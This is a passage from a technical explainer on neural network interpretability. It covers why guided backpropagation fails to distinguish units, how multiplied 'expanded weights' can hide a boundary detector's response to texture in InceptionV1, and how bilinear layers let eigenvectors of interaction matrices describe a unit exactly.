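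To see why, consider one patch y of the photograph and a large number of random first-layer filters. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that meet two conditions:

picture of the patch = Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) × wᵢ, over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0

Each of these filters partly matches the patch, because wᵢ · y is positive. The rest of their content is random and largely cancels, so the sum points roughly along y. This happens for every patch, so the photograph reappears. The connection weights hardly matter as long as enough of them are positive.

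The gradient uses the same active filters, but with both positive and negative connection weights, so the part the filters share also cancels, leaving noise. Deconvolution without pooling also gives noise, because it includes filters that don't match the patch. With pooling, the switches mostly select positions where a filter was active, so deconvolution behaves much like guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues confirmed this by adding a pooling layer to their random network, which turned the deconvolution picture from noise into a recognisable cat.

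The cancellation works well because convolutional filters are small. For 3 by 3 colour filters, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed to bring the error below 0.1. In a network where each hidden unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

Trained networks differ because their filters are not random. Edge filters, for example, block patches without edges. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the pictures from a trained network as partial recovery of the image, in which the weights determine which patches are recovered. In VGG-16, the trained convolutional layers removed the background. Giving the layers above them random weights made almost no difference to the picture, even though the classifier needs those layers to choose a class.

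They also compared pictures for two randomly chosen classes, averaged over 10,000 photographs. The gradient picture changed much more between classes than the guided and deconvolution pictures did. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it still looked the same, but the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient picture changed substantially, while the other two stayed almost the same.

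These tests used class outputs, which draw on many filters in the layers below. The picture of a second-layer unit with three strong connections sums only a few filters, too few to cancel out, so it still depends on the connections. For units in between, the objection probably becomes stronger with depth. Nie and colleagues argue that it already applies to the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, where units have such similar distributions of weights that their pictures should be nearly identical. They illustrate the similarity with two units.

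Julius Adebayo and others had made a similar point in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, still counts this test among the strongest empirical criticisms of guided backpropagation. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found a bug in the original code that had kept the guided pictures identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the pictures changed when the early layers were randomised, but they still did not depend on the later layers.

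### Why different units can get the same picture

Sixt and colleagues also found a more general way for pictures to lose information about the unit. They studied methods that divide a unit's output among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions, and repeat this down to the pixels. Each step multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Over many layers, the product of these matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same picture.

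A two-dimensional example shows this. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the perpendicular signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. The cosine rises to 0.98 after a second multiplication and 0.997 after a third. Each result is a sum of the matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so it must lie between them, and the range of possible directions narrows with each multiplication.

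Negative entries can prevent this. With the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the two signals become (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and stay perpendicular however many times the multiplication is repeated. But some matrices with negative entries still pull signals together.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. It concerns infinitely many layers, but the signals can converge quickly. In a simulation with matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that signals became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

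The theorem does not cover deconvolution or guided backpropagation, because their filters have negative weights and setting negative signals to zero makes the backward pass non-linear. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured convergence directly, by sending pairs of random signals back from the last layers of VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. For both methods, the cosine similarity between paired signals reached at least 0.99 on the way to the pixels. The plain gradient does not converge like this.

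The same measurements weaken the case for Kindermans and colleagues' remedy, which replaces a unit's weights with learned patterns. The covariance matrix in the pattern formula pulls all the patterns towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In almost every layer of VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the matrix of patterns amplified one direction more than six times as much as any other. Projecting back through several such layers gives nearly the same picture for every unit. They add that this may be desirable for recovering the signal in the data, but it does not help to tell units apart.

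The linear combination method keeps positive and negative connection weights, so the theorem does not apply to it in general. It would apply to a deep stack of Hu and colleagues' K-means layers, whose connection weights can't be negative. Each additional layer would make the units' mixtures of first-layer filters more alike. Their model had only two layers, so it had only one matrix of connection weights.

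Researchers still use guided backpropagation where a sharp map of the image is enough. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists high resolution as the main strength of guided backpropagation and deconvolution, and their failure to distinguish between classes as a weakness. Görgün and colleagues use guided backpropagation as one way to find which parts of a photograph contributed to a unit's activation, so they can keep background features out of an optimised image. A map that mostly separates objects from background is suitable for this, but it can't show why two units that respond to the same object differ.

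## Multiplied weights in the image classifier InceptionV1

Projecting a unit back through a photograph gives a sharp picture, but much of it may come from the photograph. A team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah returned to studying the weights in order to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, a task Voss and colleagues compare to working out a program from its compiled code. In an artificial network, anyone can look up whether a connection excites or inhibits and how strongly, which neuroscientists can't learn from a map of which neurons connect in a brain. Voss and colleagues knew of no earlier project that had traced meaningful algorithms in the weights between hidden layers, although Lee and colleagues' corner pictures of 2007 had come close.

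Most of the examples involve the third, fourth and fifth convolutional layers of InceptionV1, called conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. A number after the layer name identifies a unit, as in mixed3b 345.

### Expanded weights

Voss and colleagues call the product of neighbouring layers' weight matrices "expanded weights". The linear combination method uses the same product, but expanded weights can stop at a hidden layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Each weight then connects the upper unit to a lower unit, and the viewer needs to know what the lower unit responds to. Voss and colleagues usually label the lower unit with its image from activation maximisation.

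The expanded weights are computed as a gradient rather than by multiplying the matrices by hand. Every operation in the network is first made linear. For example, a ReLU can pass its input on unchanged, and pooling can take the average instead of the maximum. The gradient of the upper unit with respect to the lower layer's outputs is then the same for every image, so it gives the expanded weights directly. All slopes are equal in this linear network, which is the condition for the weighted sum to point along the gradient, but the real network may not meet that condition. The method also works on an unfamiliar model, because it doesn't require knowing where the model's software stores the weights.

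In a convolutional network, a deep unit has one expanded weight for each lower unit at each relative position. The weights for one lower unit form a small grid that can be shown in greyscale. The grid grows with every layer, since two successive 3 by 3 convolutions cover 5 by 5 positions.

Across several layers, these grids often have smooth shapes that remind Voss and colleagues of electron orbitals, though they don't know how to interpret the shapes. Some of the smoothness could come from the multiplication itself. In one dimension, applying the window (1, 1, 1) twice gives (1, 2, 3, 2, 1), which rises and falls gradually even though the window is flat.

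*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article from the same project, calls a network without its non-linearities "not a great approximation" of the real one. It recommends expanded weights for the narrower purpose of estimating how a lower unit would have affected an upper one if the units between them had been active.

### Skipping the bottlenecks

Expanded weights are particularly useful for InceptionV1 because of its bottleneck layers, which reduce the number of channels before a computationally intensive convolution. For example, connecting a layer with 256 channels directly to 96 units that each cover a 5 by 5 window would take 5 × 5 × 256 × 96 = 614,400 weights. Reducing the 256 channels to 32 first takes 8,192 weights, and the convolution then takes 76,800, which together is about a seventh as many.

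The drawback is that the 32 bottleneck units have to carry information from 256 channels, so many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Someone looking up a mixed3b unit's inputs would find only these mixtures. Multiplying the weights through the bottleneck connects the unit to the wider layer below, whose units are easier to name.

InceptionV1 also applies ReLUs after its bottlenecks. Even the expanded weights between mixed3a and mixed3b therefore leave out an activation function.

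### An absence of colour in the centre

The unit mixed3b 208 responds to black-and-white centres. Its five strongest inputs from mixed3a all distinguish black and white from colour. This roughly explains how the unit works, but the viewer still has to infer how the inputs combine. Voss and colleagues expanded the weights one layer further, to conv2d2, and displayed the 18 strongest, which show that the unit responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

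Adding up the connections emphasises what the inputs have in common over how they differ. Suppose that each of the five inputs has a weight of −1 to the same colour unit and a weight of 1 to a different unit that none of the others connect to. If mixed3b 208 has a weight of 1 to each input, its expanded weight to the colour unit is −5, and its expanded weight to each of the five other units is 1.

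The ReLUs cause little error here because all five routes from the colour unit have the same sign. Some of the inputs may be off for a given image, so the real effect of a little more colour can be anywhere from 0 to −5, but it can't be positive. In general, if every route between two units has the same sign, the expanded weight may exaggerate the effect but can't give it the wrong sign.

### A boundary detector whose inputs cancel

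When routes have opposite signs, the expanded weight can hide a strong effect completely. Voss and colleagues found this in mixed3b 345, which detects vertical boundaries between objects. A change in texture can indicate such a boundary, for instance where the fine mesh of a microphone meets a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes 15 units in mixed3a that respond to such changes. Each responds to a high frequency (fine texture) on one side and a low frequency (smooth shading) on the other, and prefers a particular orientation.

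*High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows that the boundary detector mixed3b 345 has strong positive weights to two kinds of detector, one for fine texture on each side of a boundary. The unit conv2d2 89, which responds to fine texture, excites a detector when the texture is on the side that detector responds to and inhibits it when the texture is on the other side. The two kinds respond to opposite sides, so at each position the excitatory route through one kind cancels the inhibitory route through the other. The expanded weights from conv2d2 89 to mixed3b 345 are therefore close to zero, even though fine texture strongly affects the boundary detector.

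The same thing happens in a network with two inputs, the amounts of fine texture on the left and on the right. Detector A outputs ReLU(left − right), detector B outputs ReLU(right − left), and the boundary unit adds the two outputs.

| Texture (left, right) | Detector A | Detector B | Boundary unit | Gradient of boundary unit | Prediction from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) | 0 |
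| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The expanded weights are (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0). In general, for any list of weights w and inputs x,

ReLU(w · x) + ReLU(−w · x) = |w · x|

while the weighted sum is zero, as for the earlier unit that responds equally to a striped pattern and its negative.

Better estimates of the slopes would not solve the problem. If the two kinds of boundary are equally common, each detector is active equally often, so the average gradient is also zero. The slope of the best linear fit is zero too, since the unit's output is as high for fine texture on the left as on the right. No single list of weights can describe this unit, because a linear function that rises when w · x increases must fall when w · x decreases.

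Partial cancellation can also mislead. If the boundary unit had weights of 1 to detector A and 0.8 to detector B, the expanded weights would be (0.2, −0.2). The unit would still respond with 1 or 0.8 to the two basic boundaries, but someone who kept only the largest expanded weights would probably drop both of these weights.

The picture also gives the viewer no sign that something is missing. The unit mixed3b 345 also responds to edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, so a viewer may see some of these in the expanded weights and conclude that the unit doesn't respond to texture. Other units probably have the same problem. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks the units of mixed3b by the overall strength of their connections to the texture-change detectors, and eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries. Units in later layers often ignore which side has the fine texture.

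### Keeping the two cases apart

Voss and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with such units but leave the details to a future article. One is to find the largest gradient that any image can produce between the two units. In the two-input example, the expanded weight for texture on the left is 0, but the largest gradient is 1, when detector A is active, and the smallest is −1, when detector B is active. Reporting both gradients would show that texture on the left can excite or inhibit the unit.

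The largest gradient is harder to compute than the expanded weights. Adding up the excitatory routes can overestimate it, because some units may never be active together. Suppose a unit adds ReLU(z + y − 3) and ReLU(z − y − 3), where z is at most 1. The first ReLU is active only if y is above 2, and the second only if y is below −2. Adding the two routes from z gives 2, but no input can produce a gradient above 1.

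Another option is to take the gradient on a single image. For the first boundary in the table, this gives the correct (1, −1), but it misses the opposite case. The viewer also has to choose the images, as with the projections through photographs.

The third suggestion is to compute gradients for many images and factor them into a few typical cases. For the boundary unit, the gradients are a long list of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their average may be zero, but a factorisation can recover the two patterns. If negative coefficients are allowed, a single component, (1, −1), describes every gradient, with a coefficient of 1 or −1. Otherwise, the factorisation needs two components, one for each kind of boundary. This method takes more computation and needs a representative set of images.

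*Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) treats a ReLU network as a linear model over its paths. In these terms, the boundary unit has an excitatory and an inhibitory path from each input, but expanded weights keep only the sum of the two. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* avoids some of this cancellation by handling positive and negative influences separately. This method needs no images, but it doesn't show which influences can occur together.

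### Showing the inputs side by side

Cancellation is a problem only if the connections are added up, and Voss and colleagues often display them separately. For each of a unit's strongest inputs, they print the grid of weights next to an image of what that input responds to. For mixed3b 345, this display shows the two kinds of texture-change detector side by side, both with positive weights.

The viewer then has to combine the inputs by eye, one layer at a time. This is manageable for a few inputs but hard for the 256 channels that mixed3b receives from mixed3a. The viewer also relies on images from activation maximisation to label the inputs. If one of these images is misleading, the viewer will misunderstand that input's weights even though the grid is correct.

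A more compact display has one image for each position in the grid. Voss and colleagues use activation maximisation to find an image that most activates the combination of all the inputs, weighted by their connections to the unit at that position. For a unit that detects cars, the images show windows above wheels. This is close to the original idea of drawing a deep unit as a weighted combination of lower features, but it uses a search to make the image instead of adding pictures together. Voss and colleagues warn that this display fails where a unit responds to very different things at the same position, since one image can't show them all.

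### Factoring the weights

A further way to deal with thousands of weights is to describe them with a few components. Voss and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, in a "one-sided" version that restricts only some of the numbers. With two components, it approximates each weight as

weight(position, input) ≈ s₁(position) × c₁(input) + s₂(position) × c₂(input)

The lists c₁ and c₂ measure how much each input belongs to each component, and can't contain negative numbers. The lists s₁ and s₂ show where a component excites or inhibits the unit, so their values can be positive or negative.

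For example, a texture-change detector might have these weights:

| Position | Fine texture 1 | Fine texture 2 | Smooth area 1 | Smooth area 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Right | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Without the restriction, one component with mixed signs would reproduce the table exactly. The restriction separates the inputs into a group for fine texture, (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0), and a group for smooth areas, (0, 0, 0.5, 0.4). The fine-texture group excites on the left and inhibits on the right, and the smooth group does the reverse. Each group is easier to name because all its inputs act in the same direction.

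In InceptionV1, the researchers factored the weights from conv2d2 to six texture-change detectors at once. With 192 input channels and a 3 by 3 window, the six units have 10,368 weights. Two components use only 492 numbers, 384 for the inputs and 108 for the positions. One component represents high frequencies and the other low frequencies. When the researchers tested them with artificial textures, the components responded to the expected frequencies and were mostly insensitive to orientation.

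*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar components in other networks, including some without the bottleneck that InceptionV1 has between the two layers. This makes it less likely that the result came from the bottleneck, which was a concern because a bottleneck has a structure similar to a factorisation.

The factorisation does not determine how many inputs to show. In the high-frequency component, the five inputs displayed have coefficients of 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. The fifth is still more than half the first, so there is no obvious cutoff.

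Voss and colleagues describe three further drawbacks. First, a component can itself be a mixture. For a boundary detector, the basic method puts the detectors for both directions of texture change into the same component, because the unit uses them in the same way. Second, the network applies a ReLU to each unit separately, not to a component made of several units, so it is harder to work out how a component affects the next layer. Third, each unit gets its own set of components, which makes it difficult to understand the whole network without converting them back into units.

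To view many units quickly, Voss and colleagues display three components as red, green and blue. The resulting images show where the weights are strong but not what they do. *Weight Banding*, another article from the project, uses the same method to show horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layers of several common networks.

#### The small weights

Both displays usually start from the largest weights. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the long tail of small weights matters, and that it may hide "a very important and subtle story". They raise this possibility because the network has polysemantic units, which seem to serve several purposes. A feature spread over many such units might never produce a large weight. They hope that networks trained to have few non-zero weights will make the problem easier, but consider it speculative to apply conclusions from those networks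 to ordinary ones.

Much of the network also remained unexplained. Olah (2020) says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

### Curve detectors written by hand

The strongest test of whether the team had read the weights correctly was to set some weights themselves. They chose the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, which *Curve Detectors* describes as rotated versions of the same unit that together cover all orientations. Each detector responds to a wide range of curvatures and is largely unaffected by brightness, texture and colour.

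The team concluded from the weights that InceptionV1 builds curves in stages. Edge filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors, which combine into the curve detectors of mixed3b. At each stage, a unit has positive weights to lower units that lie along its line or curve. Lee and colleagues' network built corners and long contours from edges in much the same way.

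The team then wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network according to these rules, without copying the trained weights. The resulting network had hundreds of units in five layers and about 50,000 weights. The program could be short because the units come in rotated families, and one rule can produce a whole family.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-written and trained detectors on artificial curves and found similar responses across a range of curvatures and orientations. Neel Nanda writes in his list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*, that the team also put the hand-written units into InceptionV1 and mostly recovered its original performance. He gives no percentage, and lists how much performance can be recovered as an open problem.

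Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, concludes from the similar responses that the team's account accurately reflects how the trained circuit works. The experiment supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the rules are sufficient to produce curve detectors, since different weights could give similar responses. The team's account is more plausible because they took the rules from InceptionV1's own weights.

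The result also supports reading the weights layer by layer more than it supports multiplying them. The hand-written network has activation functions between its layers, and the team didn't have to use one set of expanded weights to describe the whole route from pixels to curves. A program based on the expanded weights of mixed3b 345 would have left out that unit's response to texture changes.

Artificial curves are also an easy case. The strongest raised a trained detector's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The detector mixed3b 379 was active on only 11% of photographs, usually weakly. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand to see what activated it. By a conservative estimate, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average output. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, but a test on clean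 drawings can't confirm this.

The hand-written detectors did not reproduce the trained ones' tolerance of colour and texture, and Nanda lists adding colour as an open problem. Barely visible changes to a curve can shift the trained detectors' activation by several standard deviations. The small weights that a program with simple rules leaves out could cause this sensitivity, but the experiment did not test that.

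*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later found the same construction in a vision transformer, a very different kind of network from InceptionV1. It traced a curve detector back to line detectors, and a more complex curve detector back to simpler curves and lines.

The preferred orientations of the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 leave gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps. Gorton used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's outputs as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders also separated some polysemantic units into simpler features. The additional detectors are not apparent from any individual unit, so someone reading the weights one unit at a time would miss them.

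## Bilinear layers, whose weights can be read exactly

Multiplying the weights of InceptionV1 hid the boundary detector's response to texture, because the product leaves out the ReLUs between the layers. Another approach is to train a network without such activation functions. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) recommended bilinear layers, which instead multiply the outputs of two linear maps. The layer is still non-linear, but its weights describe the non-linearity completely. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) used this property to draw units. Like the linear combination method, this method needs only the weights, but its pictures together reproduce the unit's output exactly.

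### From pairs of filters to an interaction matrix

Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer has two filters, w and v. It computes a total with each and multiplies the two totals. For the whole layer, this is Wx times Vx, element by element, where the rows of W and V hold the filters. A unit in the next layer adds up the hidden outputs, each multiplied by its connection weight uᵢ:

h(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ(wᵢ · x)(vᵢ · x)

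Multiplying out the brackets leaves only products of two pixels. The product xⱼxₖ has the coefficient

Qⱼₖ = Σᵢ uᵢwᵢⱼvᵢₖ

Pearce and colleagues call the table Q an interaction matrix, because it gives the effect of every pair of pixels on the chosen output. In matrix form, h(x) = x'Qx.

Q is also a weighted sum over the layer below, in which each hidden unit contributes the matrix wᵢvᵢ' multiplied by its connection weight. The linear combination method adds up filters in the same way, but it has to ignore the activation function, whereas a bilinear layer has none.

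For an image of 784 pixels, Q has 614,656 entries, far too many to read. Two steps reduce it to pictures. The entries Qⱼₖ and Qₖⱼ both multiply the same product of pixels, so only their sum matters, and replacing each with their average makes Q symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix only stretches or flips: Qe = λe, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. With eigenvectors of length 1,

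h(x) = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as a filter. The unit's output exactly equals the sum of the squared dot products between the image and each filter, with the eigenvalues as weights.

### Two filters for one product

The smallest example is a unit that multiplies two pixels, h(x) = x₁x₂. Its filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its symmetric interaction matrix has the rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0). The eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Scaling these to length 1 gives

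x₁x₂ = ½ × (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − ½ × (x₁ − x₂)²/2

| Image | Squared match with (1, 1) | Squared match with (1, −1) | Half the difference | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The two eigenvectors and their eigenvalues describe this unit completely. No single filter does, because the unit responds equally to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The unit's gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is zero for a blank image and averages to zero over images with mean zero.

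A bilinear version of the boundary detector would be just as easy to read. If both of its filters are (1, −1), its output is (left − right)², which is high when there is fine texture on only one side, whether left or right. The interaction matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, 2, and its eigenvector represents the contrast between left and right.

The eigenvectors also make activation maximisation unnecessary for such a unit. Among images of a given norm, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the highest output, and its negative gives the same output. The eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue gives the lowest output, so the eigenvectors also show what inhibits the unit.

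Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, had already drawn the eigenvectors of quadratic units. They trained the units on moving 16 by 16 pixel windows of natural images to make each output change as slowly as possible. One unit's first two eigenvectors were patches of stripes a quarter of a cycle apart, with eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54. The unit therefore weights the two squared responses almost equally, and their sum stays almost the same wherever the stripes fall, as in a complex cell. The last two eigenvectors had stripes at right angles to those of the first two and inhibited the unit. Berkes and Wiskott found many of the eigenvectors in between hard to interpret, even though some had large eigenvalues.

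### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each network has a linear embedding, which turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, followed by one bilinear layer and a linear output for each class. They computed an interaction matrix and its eigenvectors for each class.

These eigenvectors have one entry per embedding dimension, rather than one per pixel. For an eigenvector e, an input image x and the embedding matrix E with transpose E', e · (Ex) = (E'e) · x, so the picture of the eigenvector is E'e. This is a weighted sum of the embedding's filters, with the entries of e as connection weights. The linear combination method is exact here because no activation function follows the embedding.

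On MNIST, the top positive eigenvector for a class usually showed a curve typical of the digit, or the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly showed evidence against a 5, such as a stroke curving upwards at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors were local edge detectors that responded, for example, to the gap between trouser legs.

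A picture of a single eigenvector can still mislead. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so it probably cancels the mistake. The formula is exact for the sum of all the terms, but someone looking at only one term can't tell what the others will subtract.

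The pictures were stable. Across five training runs, the top eigenvectors of networks of the same size had an average cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, increasing with network size. In the earlier paper, the best matches for the top eigenvectors still reached 0.5 to 0.6 between networks with embeddings of 30 and 300 numbers.

To test whether the eigenvectors affect the classification, Pearce and colleagues used them to build masks, patterns added to an image to push its classification towards a chosen digit. They computed the masks without running the network. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so the team adjusted each mask to match one eigenvector and be perpendicular to the others in a chosen set. The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled. A mask made from an eigenvector that looked like a 3 did not look like a 3, so the image that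 best isolates a filter can differ from the filter itself, even when the weights are read exactly.

### How many eigenvectors to keep

Truncating a weighted sum by connection weight can go wrong when filters overlap. The eigenvectors of one output are perpendicular, which removes this problem. If the eigenvalues are sorted by absolute value and the first k are kept, the error for any image is at most

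|λₖ₊₁| × ‖x‖²

where x is the embedded image if the network has an embedding. With eigenvalues of 4, −3, 0.2 and −0.1, for example, keeping two leaves an error of at most 0.2 for an image of norm 1. No other choice of two squared filters gives a closer approximation to the interaction matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. As with perpendicular filters, the cosine between the truncated and the full matrix is exactly the square root of the kept share of the squared eigenvalues.

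The viewer still has to decide how much error to accept, but this was easy in these classifiers because few eigenvalues were large. In the earlier paper, keeping 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and the loss shrank roughly exponentially as more were added. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues reported a loss of 0.01% when keeping only a handful.

An eigenvalue measures how strongly the unit responds to a filter, but not how often images match it. An eigenvector concentrated on pixels at the edge of the image could have a large eigenvalue but rarely matter for ordinary digits. For some of their pictures, Pearce and colleagues therefore ranked the eigenvectors by their average activation on the data, which favoured those that looked like complete digits. Unlike the eigenvalues, this ranking can't be computed from the weights alone.

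### A hidden target image

A puzzle that Stephen Casper set in 2023 provided a known answer to compare the pictures with. He had trained a classifier to label an MNIST image "true" if it was similar to a secret target image or to the target's negative, and "false" otherwise. The target was a handwritten 1. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle by combining several methods, but they needed the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

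Casper's network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to it and instead trained bilinear networks on the same task. They computed each network's interaction matrix for the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs. Each matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the rest were close to zero. The main eigenvector showed the target. The other eigenvectors seemed to fit accidents of the training data, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation, which discourages such overfitting during training.

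One picture was enough for both the target and its negative because the unit squares the match. If brightness is measured from mid-grey, the two images differ only in sign, so their squared matches are equal.

The network also needed biases to learn a threshold for "similar enough". With biases b and c, a hidden unit computes

(w · x + b)(v · x + c) = (w · x)(v · x) + (cw + bv) · x + bc

The middle term is an ordinary linear filter, and the last is a constant. Adding an input that always equals 1 puts all three terms in a single interaction matrix, so the same method still works.

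This is direct evidence that the weights can reveal what a network computes, without images or a hint. But the case is favourable, because the secret rule is close to a single squared match, which a bilinear layer can represent with one eigenvector. Most classification tasks don't have such a simple rule.

### Noisy pictures and mixed meanings

Without regularisation, the eigenvectors looked noisy and had large values near the border, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues got much clearer pictures by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference. Shifting the digits by up to seven pixels smoothed the pictures and split some patterns into several eigenvectors at different positions.

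Since the method is exact, the noise in the pictures comes from the network. Pearce and colleagues confirmed this with masks restricted to border pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of the images. These masks caused an unregularised network to misclassify digits, so it did depend on those pixels. Regularisation reduced the noise in the pictures without lowering accuracy. In the earlier paper, adding noise at every layer made the pictures clearer and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well, which pulls weights towards zero, made the pictures clearer still, with the same accuracy as without regularisation.

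The effect of noise on the number of eigenvectors worth keeping is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that more noise leaves fewer important eigenvalues, but report in an appendix that noise increased the number and weight decay reduced it.

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because e and −e give the same square. Unlike in a first-layer filter, light and dark areas in the picture therefore don't mean excitation and inhibition. Only the eigenvalue shows whether a match raises or lowers the output. Ink in the light areas alone or in the dark areas alone gives a large square, but ink in both cancels, so one eigenvector can represent two different things. For the digit 1, the second positive eigenvector had a stroke with one slant in its light area and one with another slant in its dark area.

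Requiring eigenvectors to be perpendicular can also hide the features a unit uses. Suppose a unit squares an image's match with each of two overlapping filters, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and adds the results. Its eigenvectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. They point along the sum and difference of the filters, so neither picture shows either filter. Both descriptions give the same output for every image, and Berkes and Wiskott proved that a quadratic unit always has many equivalent networks of this kind. The weights determine what the unit computes, but not which set of filters is most meaningful. Pearce and colleagues suggest that a decomposition into sparse features that need not be perpendicular might give better pictures.

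### The cost of changing the network

Few existing networks are bilinear, so using the method usually means training a new one. Many current language models come close, because they use SwiGLU, a layer that multiplies two linear maps but passes one of them through an activation function first. Pearce and colleagues found that, in small language models, SwiGLU needed 6% less training data than a bilinear layer to reach the same loss. With equal training time, there was almost no difference.

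Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, repeated the comparison with language models of about 500 million parameters and found the two kinds of layer almost equal. Models that also used a polynomial version of the attention layers needed about 4% more data. Smaller fully polynomial models did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for the standard design.

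An existing model can also be converted to use bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the activation function from the SwiGLU layers of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens (pieces of text), its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long without the change. However, a converted model may compute its answers differently from the original, so its pictures or eigenvectors may not describe the original.

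Belrose and Rigg leave the network unchanged, approximate it with a quadratic function, and draw that function's eigenvectors. For the digit network, which they had also fitted with linear functions, the quadratic approximation accounted for more than 95% of the variance of the outputs on samples from their Gaussian model of the digits, even at the end of training. The quadratic picture of the digit 3 became recognisable later in training than the linear one, and developed visual artefacts towards the end of a very long run. For an ordinary network, the eigenvectors are therefore often a good approximation, but they are not guaranteed to be exact.

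*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the method to the convolutional layers of an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The interaction matrix covers only pairs of values within one window, so each eigenvector is a small filter that the layer applies at every position. With a 3 by 3 window and 32 input channels, for example, each output has 288 filters. Above the first layer, these filters still need to be translated into pixels.

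### Deeper bilinear networks

One bilinear layer multiplies pixels in pairs. A second layer multiplies pairs of those results, giving products of four pixels, and L layers give products of up to 2ᴸ pixels. For a 784-pixel image, a complete table of four-pixel products would have about 380 billion entries.

Pearce and colleagues avoided this table in a two-layer MNIST network by working down from the output. Each second-layer eigenvector is a direction in the first layer's output, so it has its own interaction matrix and its own eigenvectors, which form a tree. With 300 numbers per layer, each digit has 300 second-layer eigenvectors and 90,000 first-layer ones. Pearce and colleagues doubted that the method would scale to large models.

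The tree was still readable near the top because each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch contained sharp lines specific to a 6, while the negative branch contained vaguer 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the negative branch rejects digits that only roughly resemble a 6.

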